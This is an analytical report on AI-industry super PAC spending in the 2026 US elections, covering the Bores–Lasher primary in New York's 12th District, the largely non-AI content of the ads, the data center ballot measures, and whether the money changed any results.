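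| Hart Research, March 9–13 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 31% |
| Honan Strategy Group, April 16–22 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| Hart Research, May 6–9 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| GQR, May 12–14 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | 20%, with other candidates |
| Tavern Research, May 11–15 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
| Emerson College, May 16–17 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| **Result, June 23** | **34.9%** | **38.9%** | **10.9%** | **6.1%** | |

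Most of the money for Bores arrived after Emerson's poll, and Nguyen found no later public polls except some that used prediction-market data. Between the Emerson poll and the vote, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher gained 17. Even with the late advertising for him, Bores did not win a larger share of the undecided voters than Lasher, though he might have done worse without it.

Lasher finished 4,303 votes ahead of Bores, 41,940 to 37,637. He won the Upper West Side easily and took many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected to go to Bores. Bores did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

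"I won't be taking my cues from either of you," Lasher told the two big AI companies in a victory speech quoted by City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

### Did the attack work?

Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result among the group's first victories in a competitive race. The Palantir ads could plausibly have decided it, since Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, about 2% of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead.

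The Upper East Side results fit this account, but they also fit others. Bores represented the area in the Assembly, so he should have been strong there. The attacks may have cost him support among voters who already knew him, but Bloomberg's money may equally have won those voters for Lasher.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the attack backfired. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of Congress. Calvin also argued that the group didn't celebrate because it knew it hadn't caused the defeat. Asked about the result, Leading the Future co-leader Josh Vlasto spoke only of backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails."

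That silence is weak evidence, since a group that says it supports guardrails has good reason not to gloat over the defeat of a candidate who wrote some. The polling claim is also hard to check, because the only poll in the table that shows Bores in single digits is from February, two months after the first attack ad.

There is better evidence that the fight made Bores known. The Democratic strategist Liz Smith told Nguyen that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before the AI companies went after him. By February only 12% of his campaign's contributions had come from inside the district, and most had come from outside New York City, which suggests that national attention brought in much of his money. Larsen intended his group to counter the attacks, so at least that money probably would not have come without them.

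Leading the Future's ads could therefore have taken votes from Bores, while the decision to run them still left him stronger overall than if the group had ignored him. Someone who saw the Palantir ad may have liked him less, but the news that billionaires were trying to stop him brought him donors, press coverage and $20 million in friendly advertising.

His rise in the polls does not settle the matter, because Lasher rose even further, from 8% in early February to 38.9%, without any attack from the AI industry. Schlossberg and Conway lost support as the vote approached, and undecided voters had to choose a candidate.

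### Local backing, and two candidates who agreed on AI

Lasher had worked for Nadler, Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul, and all three endorsed him. Nadler's support mattered most on the Upper West Side, which had carried Nadler to victory in 2022, when redistricting forced him into a primary against Carolyn Maloney, the Upper East Side's longtime representative. Transformer reported in March that prediction markets gave Lasher a large lead. The two AI networks had spent only $2.55 million by then and most of the advertising had not yet appeared, so traders seem to have expected Lasher to win because of his local advantages.

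Bores also had local support, including endorsements from Maloney, the city's teachers' union and the state AFL-CIO. Lasher's win was not simply a case of neighborhood ties beating outside money, because his most generous endorser also spent $10 million.

Bores and Lasher differed little on AI policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, and Bores had co-sponsored a state bill for a one-year moratorium. In an interview with The New Yorker, Bores could not name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed. The two sponsors of the RAISE Act together won almost 74% of the vote, so the result is not evidence that supporting AI regulation loses a candidate votes.

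The result still mattered to the AI groups. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and had made AI his main legislative subject, so he would probably have spent more time on it in Congress than Lasher will. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, who said Public First had wanted to be able to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion." Because Bores lost, Public First could not make that claim despite spending $15 million.

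The fight probably turned Bores into a serious contender, and Lasher's local support, helped by Bloomberg's money, probably beat him. The attack ads may have added the last four points, but the available evidence is not enough to show whether they did.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence on whether the attacks worked would be polls that asked the same voters, before December 2025 and again in June, whether they had heard of Bores and whether they liked him. If the attacks worked, opinions of him should have fallen among people who remembered the Palantir ads. If they backfired, more people should have heard of him without liking him less, and his donations should have jumped in the days after each ad.

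The effect of direct mail could be easier to measure than that of television, which reached the whole district. Think Big reported spending $70,738 on mailers on June 15 alone. A researcher with the mailing list could survey households that received the mailers and similar ones that did not, then compare how they said they voted.

To test how much local endorsements mattered, researchers would need to know when late deciders chose Lasher and what they had heard about his backers. Data from this district could not show whether voters reward support for AI rules, because the leading candidates did not disagree about them. Both networks polled the district during the campaign, so they may already have some of the missing evidence about the ads.

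## What did the advertisements say, and how did voters react to AI money?

Most of the ads that AI super PACs ran in 2026 did not mention AI. They presented candidates as allies or opponents of President Trump, or as people who would lower the cost of living, depending on the voters they targeted. AI became a common subject of campaign ads only in the fall, when candidates, most of them Democrats, began attacking data centers. On November 3, voters in ten states sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

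### What the ads were about

In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that researchers with a library of more than 175 ads, opened by the Tech Oversight Project in June, also said most did not discuss AI. The Texas Tribune came to the same conclusion about the super PACs active in Texas. Brown reported that television ads and fliers from AI and crypto groups in Illinois "only occasionally alluded to their industries" and focused on fighting the Trump administration.

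These collections overlap, and Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026), which hosts the library, warns that it cannot include every digital ad. "Most" is therefore safer than an exact percentage.

The table shows five typical ads, none of which mentions AI. MAGA stands for Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again".

| Candidate | Who paid | Main message |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R), Texas | American Mission (Leading the Future) | A "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior" |
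| Jessica Steinmann (R), Texas | American Mission (Leading the Future) | American innovation, support for police, a lower cost of living |
| Ben McAdams (D), Utah | Think Big (Leading the Future) | "Fought back against MAGA" |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R), Texas | Defending Our Values (Public First) | Favorable to Trump |
| Colin Allred (D), Texas | Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | Critical of Trump |

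Leading the Future therefore paid for ads that praised one candidate for belonging to Trump's movement and another for resisting it. *'I got crushed'*, a Los Angeles Times report by Wieder, describes similarly generic ads from AI-funded groups. One quoted Trump's praise for Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and another credited Representative Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, with "standing up to big pharma" and fighting for local jobs.

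In this respect, the AI groups' ads resembled other political ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic project that studies political advertising, examined broadcast television ads in House races from January 2025 to mid-June 2026. Trump was mentioned in 73% of Republican candidates' ads, 53% of Democratic candidates' ads and 48% of outside groups' ads.

New York's 12th District was the main exception. Both networks ran ads there about the RAISE Act, although the best-known attack on Alex Bores was about immigration enforcement. The networks' nonprofits also talked about AI more than their super PACs did, because issue ads have to address an issue, while a super PAC can help a candidate win without mentioning AI.

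### Two ads for Texas Republicans

American Mission's ad for Gober ran before the March primary and said he "knows how to win a fight." Its only reference to technology was a line about investing in Texas to "defeat China." The group spent about $372,000 to air it, according to AdImpact figures in The Texas Tribune.

Leading the Future did talk about AI in New York. The network's first ad against Bores attacked his AI law, according to a CNN report carried by KION that also covered the Gober ad. The group wanted to discredit that law, but in Texas it only wanted Gober to win a Republican primary, and loyalty to Trump was a better argument for that. American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising on Gober's behalf in the primary but never told voters why it was interested in the race.

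Public First's ad for De La Cruz used the same approach. Defending Our Values had spent almost $480,000 supporting him by the March primary. The online ad that Koltai examined appealed to Trump's supporters without mentioning AI. The group could truthfully have advertised his support for chip export controls and better security at AI labs. Republican primary voters would probably have liked both policies, which can be presented as ways to beat China.

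Public First's omission of AI is more surprising than Leading the Future's. Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid the subject, because polls showed that most voters were skeptical of AI. Public First's position was popular, and the network had said it wanted to make AI a normal campaign topic. An ad that doesn't mention AI can help elect De La Cruz, but it doesn't make AI a campaign topic. Texans who saw both ads could not have told from them which sponsor wanted stricter AI rules.

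### Why a single-issue group talks about something else

Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the super PACs' strategy was "to elect kindred spirits" rather than to change anyone's mind. If a candidate already supports the kind of AI law a super PAC wants, its ads only have to persuade voters to choose that candidate, for whatever reason.

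AI was not among the leading priorities for Congress that likely voters picked in Navigator Research's *Expanding the Battleground* (2026). The progressive polling project surveyed 2,400 likely voters in Alaska, Iowa, Ohio and Texas in late August. Asked to pick five priorities, 48% included inflation and the cost of living, 47% government corruption, 36% jobs and the economy, and 34% health care.

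A popular position can still be a poor subject for an ad. Suppose 75 of 100 undecided voters want stricter AI rules, but only five would choose a candidate because of that issue. An ad about AI can win at most those five, and it may win none if the opponent wants the same rules. An ad about grocery prices could reach nearly half of the 100.

Other groups used this approach before the AI industry did. Brown compared the Illinois ads to those of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel group that has often spent heavily in Democratic primaries on ads about subjects other than Israel.

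### Does this hide the sponsors' purpose?

Critics say the advertising misleads voters. Adam Green, co-founder of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, told Brown that corporate money was being used "to paint corporate-backed candidates as fearless progressives." Tiffany Muller, who runs the campaign finance group End Citizens United, told The Texas Tribune that the super PACs "are expecting a return on that investment." On this view, voters should know what return the sponsor wants before they decide whether to trust its ad. They can't learn that from committee names such as "Jobs and Democracy" and "American Mission," which could belong to almost any cause.

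Neither Think Big nor Jobs and Democracy responded to the charge when the Associated Press asked about Illinois. There is a reasonable defense of the ads, though. The super PACs' names appear in federal filings within days, many of the candidates describe their views on AI on their own websites, and no law requires an ad to be about its sponsor's main interest. A union that wants higher wages, for example, may run ads about abortion.

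That defense shows that the ads were legal and that a determined voter could find out who was behind them. It answers Green less convincingly, because few people who see a 30-second ad will look up the committee, then its parent, then the parent's donors. The practice also limits what the groups can claim from a win. Gober's primary victory shows that Republicans in his district liked a Trump conservative, so neither he nor Leading the Future can claim that those voters endorsed light AI regulation.

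### AI ads in the fall

AI appeared in far more campaign ads by the fall, but the increase came mainly from candidates and party groups. Most of their ads were about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026) reported that television stations had aired 15,000 ads about data centers by early September, at a cost of $7.6 million. The number of ads rose from 5,100 in July to 7,100 in August. More than 700 candidates had run digital ads on the subject by the end of September, according to Greenwood's *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (2026).

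Campaigns and outside groups had spent $173 million on general-election ads about data centers by October 31, according to AdImpact data reported in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). The earlier figure covered only television, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the difference in coverage alone is unlikely to explain a more than twentyfold increase. The $173 million is also more than twice what all AI super PACs spent on congressional races during the whole cycle.

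Almost all of these ads were negative. When Axios asked AdImpact for a commercial that made an openly positive case for data centers, the firm could not find one. Democrats spent $140 million of the total and Republicans spent $28 million. More than half of the money went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million and Republicans spent nothing. In one state legislative race outside Philadelphia, however, the parties together spent more than $4 million, split about equally.

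Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding technology companies accountable in 136 races for Congress and governor, and put their cost at about $60 million. That is less than half of what AdImpact counted for Democrats' data center ads alone, so the two must define or price such ads differently. Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has a reason to stress how widespread the ads were. The contrast with earlier elections is still striking, since the report found only two Democratic ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024.

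The most common theme in these ads was that technology companies and data centers raised the cost of living or corrupted Washington. Those were also the top two concerns in Navigator's survey. Data centers let candidates connect AI to issues voters already cared about, which a promise to make companies publish safety plans would not have done. Some campaigns addressed AI more directly. In late October, Democrats began spending $4 million on ads about voters' anxiety over AI in four competitive Republican-held House districts, according to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026).

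Ads also attacked candidates over their support from AI groups. In North Carolina, one ad criticized Laurie Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC. In Nebraska, an ad accused Senator Pete Ricketts of supporting tax giveaways to Meta, although the AI money spent on his behalf came from Public First, which wants stricter rules for companies like Meta.

### What voters thought about AI rules and AI money

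Voters strongly favored safety over innovation when asked about AI in general. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, asked, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Of those polled, 76% chose safety, 12% chose innovation, and the rest were not sure. The parties differed little, with 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans choosing safety. The poll's margin of error was four points.

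A poll in Iowa and Ohio had a similar result, with AI safety measures winning over more than 70% of voters (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*). These polls show which way voters lean, but not what trade-offs they would accept. "Safety" is an attractive word, and the September question did not say what it would involve, so someone who chose it might want mandatory testing of frontier models, protection for children from chatbots, or fewer layoffs. Both AI networks could claim to agree with the 76%, since Leading the Future also says it supports guardrails.

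The poll most often cited to show that AI money hurts candidates is weaker evidence. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about three-quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll and had a direct interest in the result, because its strategy was to make candidates afraid of the industry's money.

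The sample was large, and the finding is probably right about the direction of opinion, but the size of the effect is much less certain. A Republican who says AI money would make them "less likely" to support a hypothetical candidate may still vote for the Republican. The effect also depends on voters knowing who paid for an ad, and the ads gave them little help in finding out. "AI super PAC" could also describe Guardrails itself, since some of its backers work at AI companies. Voters who dislike the label may not distinguish between groups that want more regulation and groups that want less.

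In October, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported in *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) that voters in key states thought worse of AI money than of AIPAC money. This may well be the same survey, so it should not count as separate confirmation. In September, the site published *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants* (2026), though the article's summary describes the voters only as "wary of AI companies."

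Opinion seems to have hardened during the year. After the Illinois primaries in March, the political scientist Brian Gaines told Brown that people were wary of AI "but they don't know what to think yet." By April, according to Axios, advocacy groups were urging Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's help. The ad against Buckhout is better evidence than these polls that some campaigns thought AI money was a weakness, because a campaign that airs one attack gives up the chance to air another.

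### The data center votes

Of the 41 data center ballot measures, 21 were in Ohio and seven were in Illinois (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Voters in the Ohio communities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, a limit that rules out large AI facilities. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centers completely. All seven Illinois votes went against data centers, but some were only advisory.

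*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same national result. That result overstates how one-sided national opinion was, because these were local votes, which are more likely to be held where residents have already organized against a project. But opposition extended beyond those places. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers. Unlike Guardrails, the university had no stake in the election, so its poll is some of the best evidence of a broad backlash.

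Voters opposed data centers mostly for practical reasons. Trapnell reports that they worried about water, noise, land and strain on the electric grid. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had fought these projects for years. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds that voters wanted local control.

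Taxes were also an issue in Texas, where James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites research projecting that the exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had connected the tax break with their schools closing.

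### How much this has to do with AI safety

The ballot measures had little direct connection to the laws that Public First and Leading the Future were fighting over. If Piqua bans data centers, a developer can build in another town and train the same model there, with or without safety tests. New York's RAISE Act would apply to that model wherever the company trained it, but would not lower electricity bills. Enough local bans could slow AI development by making computing power scarce, but a few dozen communities are too few.

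People also divide differently over data centers and AI regulation. A voter can welcome a data center for its jobs and still want strict rules for the models it runs, while another may oppose a data center nearby and have no opinion about catastrophic risk. Liz Shuler, president of the labor federation AFL-CIO, said in October that "data centers will be built," in a report that also described strong support for AI safety measures. Neither AI network had made data centers a main part of its platform, so neither can treat the ballot results as an endorsement of its views on regulation.

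But the same distrust of AI companies probably contributed to both. When Rick Claypool of Public Citizen explained to Sledge why the super PACs had pulled back, he listed data centers together with AI systems "that no one asked for" and that might take people's jobs or even kill people. Candidates also made the connection. Stan reported that a Democrat in South Carolina called her AI-backed opponent "Data Center Darline". Such anger can help a candidate who favors AI safety rules, but a legislator could also satisfy much of it by ending a tax break or making data centers pay more for electricity, without passing any law on how companies test their models.

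## Did the spending change who won?

AI money may have decided a few close primaries in 2026, but there is little sign that it changed any result in November. By early July each network had won more than 90% of its primaries, in Leading the Future's case in large part because it usually backed favorites. In the contested general elections, a candidate's party predicted the result far better than which AI group had supported the candidate.

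### Wins and losses

In a July 9 analysis republished by Rep. Lieu's office, CNBC counted 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had backed in primaries. Twenty-five had won, two had not yet faced voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. The group had also opposed Alex Bores, who lost in New York. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores lost. Candidates backed by Leading the Future had therefore won 96% of decided primaries, and those backed by Public First had won 91%.

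These rates dropped in November because several primary winners from both networks, such as Alexandra Mealer in Texas and Aaron Flint in Montana, lost the general election. After the election, Bloomberg reported that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed (59%) had won. Leading the Future's rate for the whole year was probably much higher, because in the fall it mostly backed candidates in safe seats.

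The table leaves out safe seats and shows how the main groups did in primaries and in general elections that turned into real contests.

| Group | Primaries | Contested general elections |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won 25 of 26 decided by July 9; opposed Bores, who lost | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost; Moskowitz won |
| Public First | Won 10 of 11 by July 9 | De La Cruz, Mealer, Singer and Marques lost; Ricketts, Poindexter and Brooks won; Evans, whom it opposed, lost |
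| Alliance for a Better Future | No count | Rogers, Collins, Hinson and Marshall lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Supported Bores, who lost | All five candidates it opposed lost |

White's *Election results*, a page of the Tech Influence Watch tracker, covers the combined primary spending of crypto and AI super PACs in 88 seats. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of those seats, or 91%. But only 72% of the $133.8 million they spent was spent on the winning side, because they spent more per seat where they lost.

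### How Fairshake reached 92%

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC whose method Leading the Future copied, also advertised its success by counting races. After the election, its spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it entered, or about 92%. White, who counted 84 wins in 92 races, sorted them by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported candidates who lost.

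The same campaign therefore had a success rate of 92% across all races, 56% in competitive races, and about 50% when measured by money spent. In competitive general elections, it won one of four. Its losing candidates were Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and two House Republicans, Bill Huizenga of Michigan and Bryan Steil of Wisconsin. Steil chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, so the industry also lost an important ally.

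A win rate is informative only when compared with each candidate's chance of winning before the spending. If each of Leading the Future's 28 primary candidates already had a 90% chance, about 25 would win on average even if the network's ads had no effect, and 25 had won by July. The real chances varied, and some of these candidates faced hard races, but 90% is a plausible guess because several already had President Trump's endorsement or sat in Congress.

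The easiest wins were in seats like New Jersey's 5th District, where crypto and AI super PACs spent $512,385 supporting Representative Josh Gottheimer. Raters considered the seat solidly Democratic, and no tracked super PAC spent anything on his Republican opponent. His victory improved the record of every group that supported him.

Two groups can also claim the same win, as in Nebraska's Senate race. Public First spent about $263,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts in his primary, which was not in doubt. Fairshake then spent $13.5 million, about 50 times as much, in the general election opposing Dan Osborn, an independent who came unexpectedly close to unseating Ricketts.

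### How little went to contested general elections

Sledge found in an October 29 analysis for The Intercept that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The analysis used FEC records and independent ratings of how close each race was. The industry had entered close contests earlier, in the spring. The two large networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, most of it where the outcome was in doubt, and $21.3 million of that went to the fight over Bores.

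The 5% figure is consistent with the networks' separate totals, which imply a share of 4% to 6%, depending on how much of Public First's money went to competitive races.

Sledge warned that there was still time for a last-minute flurry of spending. Leading the Future added about $2.6 million in the final week, but even if all of it had gone to competitive races, the two networks' share would have risen only to about 10%.

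White's figures seem to contradict this. White's results page shows that crypto and AI super PACs spent $112 million on the general election, of which $92.4 million, or 83%, went to races that forecasters rated a toss-up or only leaning toward one side. But that total excludes the primaries, where AI groups did most of their spending, and is mostly crypto money. Crypto groups spent $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone, more than both AI networks spent on all their races combined.

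### Five contested races

Sataua collected results for the closest races in which AI super PACs had supported a candidate. The percentages below are from the first days after the vote (South Carolina's are from the later count), so certified totals may differ slightly.

| Race | AI money | When most of it was spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Primary runoff and general election | Lost to Annie Andrews (D), 46.6% to 51.1% |
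| Nebraska Senate | $262,625 to $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Primary | Beat Dan Osborn (I), 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Montana 1st | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | Mainly the primary | Lost to Sam Forstag (D), 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), $612,000 against her | Support in the primary, attacks in the general election | Lost to Don Davis (D), 46.8% to 50.1% |
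| Florida 25th | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R), $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Singer's in the primary | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

In most of these races, the supporting money paid for primary ads, which ran months before November and were aimed at a smaller electorate. Leading the Future's ads were meant to win Buckhout the nomination, and she got it, so her later loss to Davis is poor evidence that the ads failed. The same is true of Public First's help for Singer. These results show that a nomination was less likely to lead to a seat in 2026 than the groups had expected when they bought the ads.

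The two networks supported different candidates in Florida's 25th but mostly did not compete directly. Public First spent its money helping Singer get past other Republicans. As of October 26, The Intercept had found Leading the Future spending in only one competitive general election, Graham's. Leading the Future's money for Moskowitz therefore either came earlier or went to a race that raters did not consider close at the time.

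Guardrails Alliance did spend $612,000 directly on the general election in North Carolina, and that race had the smallest margin of the five. Davis won it by 3.3 points, so the ads would have decided the result only if they moved about one voter in 60 from Buckhout to Davis. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for one group's ads in a race where both parties were also advertising.

South Carolina was the only one of the five where an AI group spent millions on a general election. White puts the AI money for Graham at nearly $4.1 million. Sataua's figure of $4.8 million covers both American Mission, which is Leading the Future's committee for Republicans, and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers. Stan links both committees to Leading the Future, but Sataua links only American Mission to it, so the lower figure may be safer for the network's own spending.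 On either count, this was the most the industry spent on a competitive general election, and Graham lost by almost 92,000 votes.

### Separating the money from the swing

Democrats gained seats nearly everywhere in November. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) lists seven Senate seats that had changed hands by the next morning, including those in Kansas and South Carolina. It also cites an NBC projection that Democrats would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993. In a year like that, most Republicans in close races were going to lose regardless of who paid for their ads.

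The results fit that explanation. On November 4, White reported that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far. By her account, AI groups had spent money in nine of the twelve. The side they backed lost six of those and won two, and in the other, North Carolina, they had spent on both sides. Her figures add up to about $7.6 million of AI money for the losing side in these nine races and $2.5 million for the winning side, including primary spending.

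AI groups supported a Republican in eight of the nine races, and only one of those Republicans, Ricketts, won. Their support came from groups with quite different aims: Leading the Future, Public First and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future. In the ninth race, in Colorado, Public First spent money against a Republican, Gabe Evans, who also lost. If AI policy had driven these results, candidates backed by the side favoring stronger regulation should have done noticeably better than the rest, whatever their party. Marques had that side's support in Alabama and still lost, in a district drawn to favor Republicans.

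Republicans also lost close races where no AI super PAC had spent anything. Citation Needed lists three of the losing candidates: Representatives Mike Lawler of New York and Zach Nunn of Iowa, and Michael Whatley, who ran for the Senate in North Carolina. All three had received direct donations from people in the AI industry, but a few donations are trivial compared with the cost of a contested race. The comparison is rough because the super PACs did not choose their races at random, but it suggests that many AI-backed Republicans would have lost anyway.

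The swing also inflates the records of the groups that backed Democrats. Public First helped Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, and both won. Guardrails Alliance's perfect record in the fall includes four Republicans. Supporting Democrats and attacking Republicans was a good way to build a winning record in 2026, whatever the ads said, just as Leading the Future's support for safe Republicans would have been in an ordinary year.

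South Carolina allows a better comparison, because voters there chose a senator and a governor on the same day. Trump won the state by 17.9 points in 2024, and Lindsey Graham won the Senate seat by 10.3 points in 2020 (Silverman and Frank, 2026, *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*). Graham died in July, and his sister Darline took over the seat and ran for a full term with Trump's support. Her loss to Annie Andrews was a swing of more than 22 points from Trump's result.

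But the Republican candidate for governor, Alan Wilson, won on the same ballot, 51.6% to 47.1%. Republicans also won slightly more votes than Democrats across the state's seven House races. Graham received about 99,000 fewer votes than Wilson, a gap large enough to have decided the Senate race. The national swing made Graham vulnerable, but something specific to the Senate race must explain the rest.

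Wilson was the state's attorney general and had been through a long primary campaign, while Graham had been a senator for less than four months. Andrews may also have been a stronger candidate than the Democrat who ran against Wilson. The AI money could also have hurt Graham, since Andrews attacked her over it. The election returns are consistent with all of these explanations. But it is hard to argue that the $4.8 million gave Graham a large advantage, because the Republican at the top of the state ticket did about five points better. She might have lost by more without the ads.

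### Where advertising can change votes

Political scientists have tested campaign persuasion much more carefully than anyone could using the 2026 results. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments. In a typical experiment, a campaign sends mail or canvassers to randomly chosen voters, and researchers later ask those voters and a similar group that was not contacted whom they support. Because contact is random, any lasting difference between the groups is the effect of the contact.

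Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. By the fall, most voters know which party each candidate belongs to, and most of them choose on that basis. Contact months before the election did change some minds, but the effect faded before people voted. The exceptions were mainly campaigns that opposed candidates with unusually unpopular positions and worked hard to find persuadable voters. Persuasion was also more successful in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to decide.

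There is somewhat better evidence that television ads win votes. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, 2022) examined general elections from 2000 to 2018 by comparing neighboring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different amounts of advertising. Candidates who aired more ads than their opponents gained votes, and the gains were much larger in races for lower offices than for president. The ads worked mainly by changing people's choices rather than by getting more supporters to vote.

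These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits, while the television study measured the effect of a sustained advantage in advertising. In both, persuasion is easiest when voters know little about the candidates. In the television study, the effect depends on the difference between the two sides' advertising, so a super PAC that matches its opponent's ads may only cancel them out.

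By this standard, the AI groups were sensible to put most of their money into primaries. Suppose 60,000 people vote in a House primary and ads persuade 2% of them (1,200 people) to switch from one leading candidate to the other. That changes the gap between the two by 2,400 votes, enough to decide a close primary. In South Carolina's general election, about 46,000 people would have had to switch from Andrews to Graham to change the result, and nearly all of them knew which candidate was the Republican.

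The AI groups' spending is most likely to have changed the result in races such as Representative Valerie Foushee's close primary in North Carolina and the Texas runoffs, but even there its effect is uncertain. Foushee was already in Congress, so voters knew her better than most primary candidates. In New York's 12th District, where the networks spent the most, two well-funded sides advertised against each other, and the effects may have largely cancelled out.

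Any goodwill that ads created for Buckhout in March, for example, had eight months to fade before she faced Davis. The primary money could still affect November by changing who was on the ballot. If Public First's $740,000 against Daniel Franzese is why Florida Republicans nominated Singer, it may have affected their chances against Moskowitz, but nobody knows whether Franzese would have done better or worse.

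### Did AI money hurt its own candidates?

The industry's critics argue that its support became a liability for candidates. Tech Oversight Project points out that campaigns poll and test a message before paying to broadcast it. More than 130 Democratic campaigns ran ads about holding technology companies accountable, which the group calls "profound and decisive" evidence that the message works.

The argument has some force, because campaigns test their ads and so many separate campaigns are unlikely to have misread their polling in the same way. But campaigns also copy each other, and a message that does well in a test can still fail to change votes once the other side replies. Many of these ads also attacked Republicans for favors to large technology companies in general, without mentioning who had funded the candidate.

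"Data Center Darline" is the clearest case in which the funding itself became part of the attack, and it fits the main exception in Kalla and Broockman's research. Data centers were unpopular, Graham's support from the industry was public, and Republican-leaning voters had a specific reason not to vote for her. She ran behind other Republicans, but either a backlash or her short time in office could explain that. A survey asking people who voted for both Wilson and Andrews about their reasons would be far more useful than further analysis of the returns.

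A Republican could also benefit from attacking AI money. Axios reported in June that Doug Fiefia had won election to the Utah state Senate after months of public defiance on AI safety. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he responded by making AI super PACs and technology billionaires a theme of his campaign. How much the message helped him is unclear from one state race, but it evidently did not stop Republican-leaning Utah voters from choosing him.

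If ads about AI moved votes in the fall, most of the effect probably came from the Democrats' ads about data centers, which cost about 14 times what Leading the Future spent on the whole general election.

### What the groups can claim

Independent accounts of the results were much less favorable to the industry than its own. According to White, crypto and AI super PACs won every race that was safe for their candidates, but most of their spending in competitive races supported candidates who lost. WIRED, in an article that Stan draws on, judged that Leading the Future had not really affected the midterms.

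These verdicts are fair for November but somewhat harsh for the year as a whole. Leading the Future wanted allies in Congress, and it has some among the primary winners it backed, though it cannot show that its spending made them win. Bores, whose defeat it spent the most to secure, also lost, but Micah Lasher's local support explains that result at least as well as the spending does.

Public First's description of the results as a "crushing blow" to the industry is also weak, because it treats Leading the Future's losses as a judgment on AI policy. Voters in Florida's 25th District elected Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future supported, over Singer, whom Public First supported, and few would take that as a vote for lighter regulation. Leading the Future's losses and Moskowitz's win are both what one would expect in a year when Democrats were winning.

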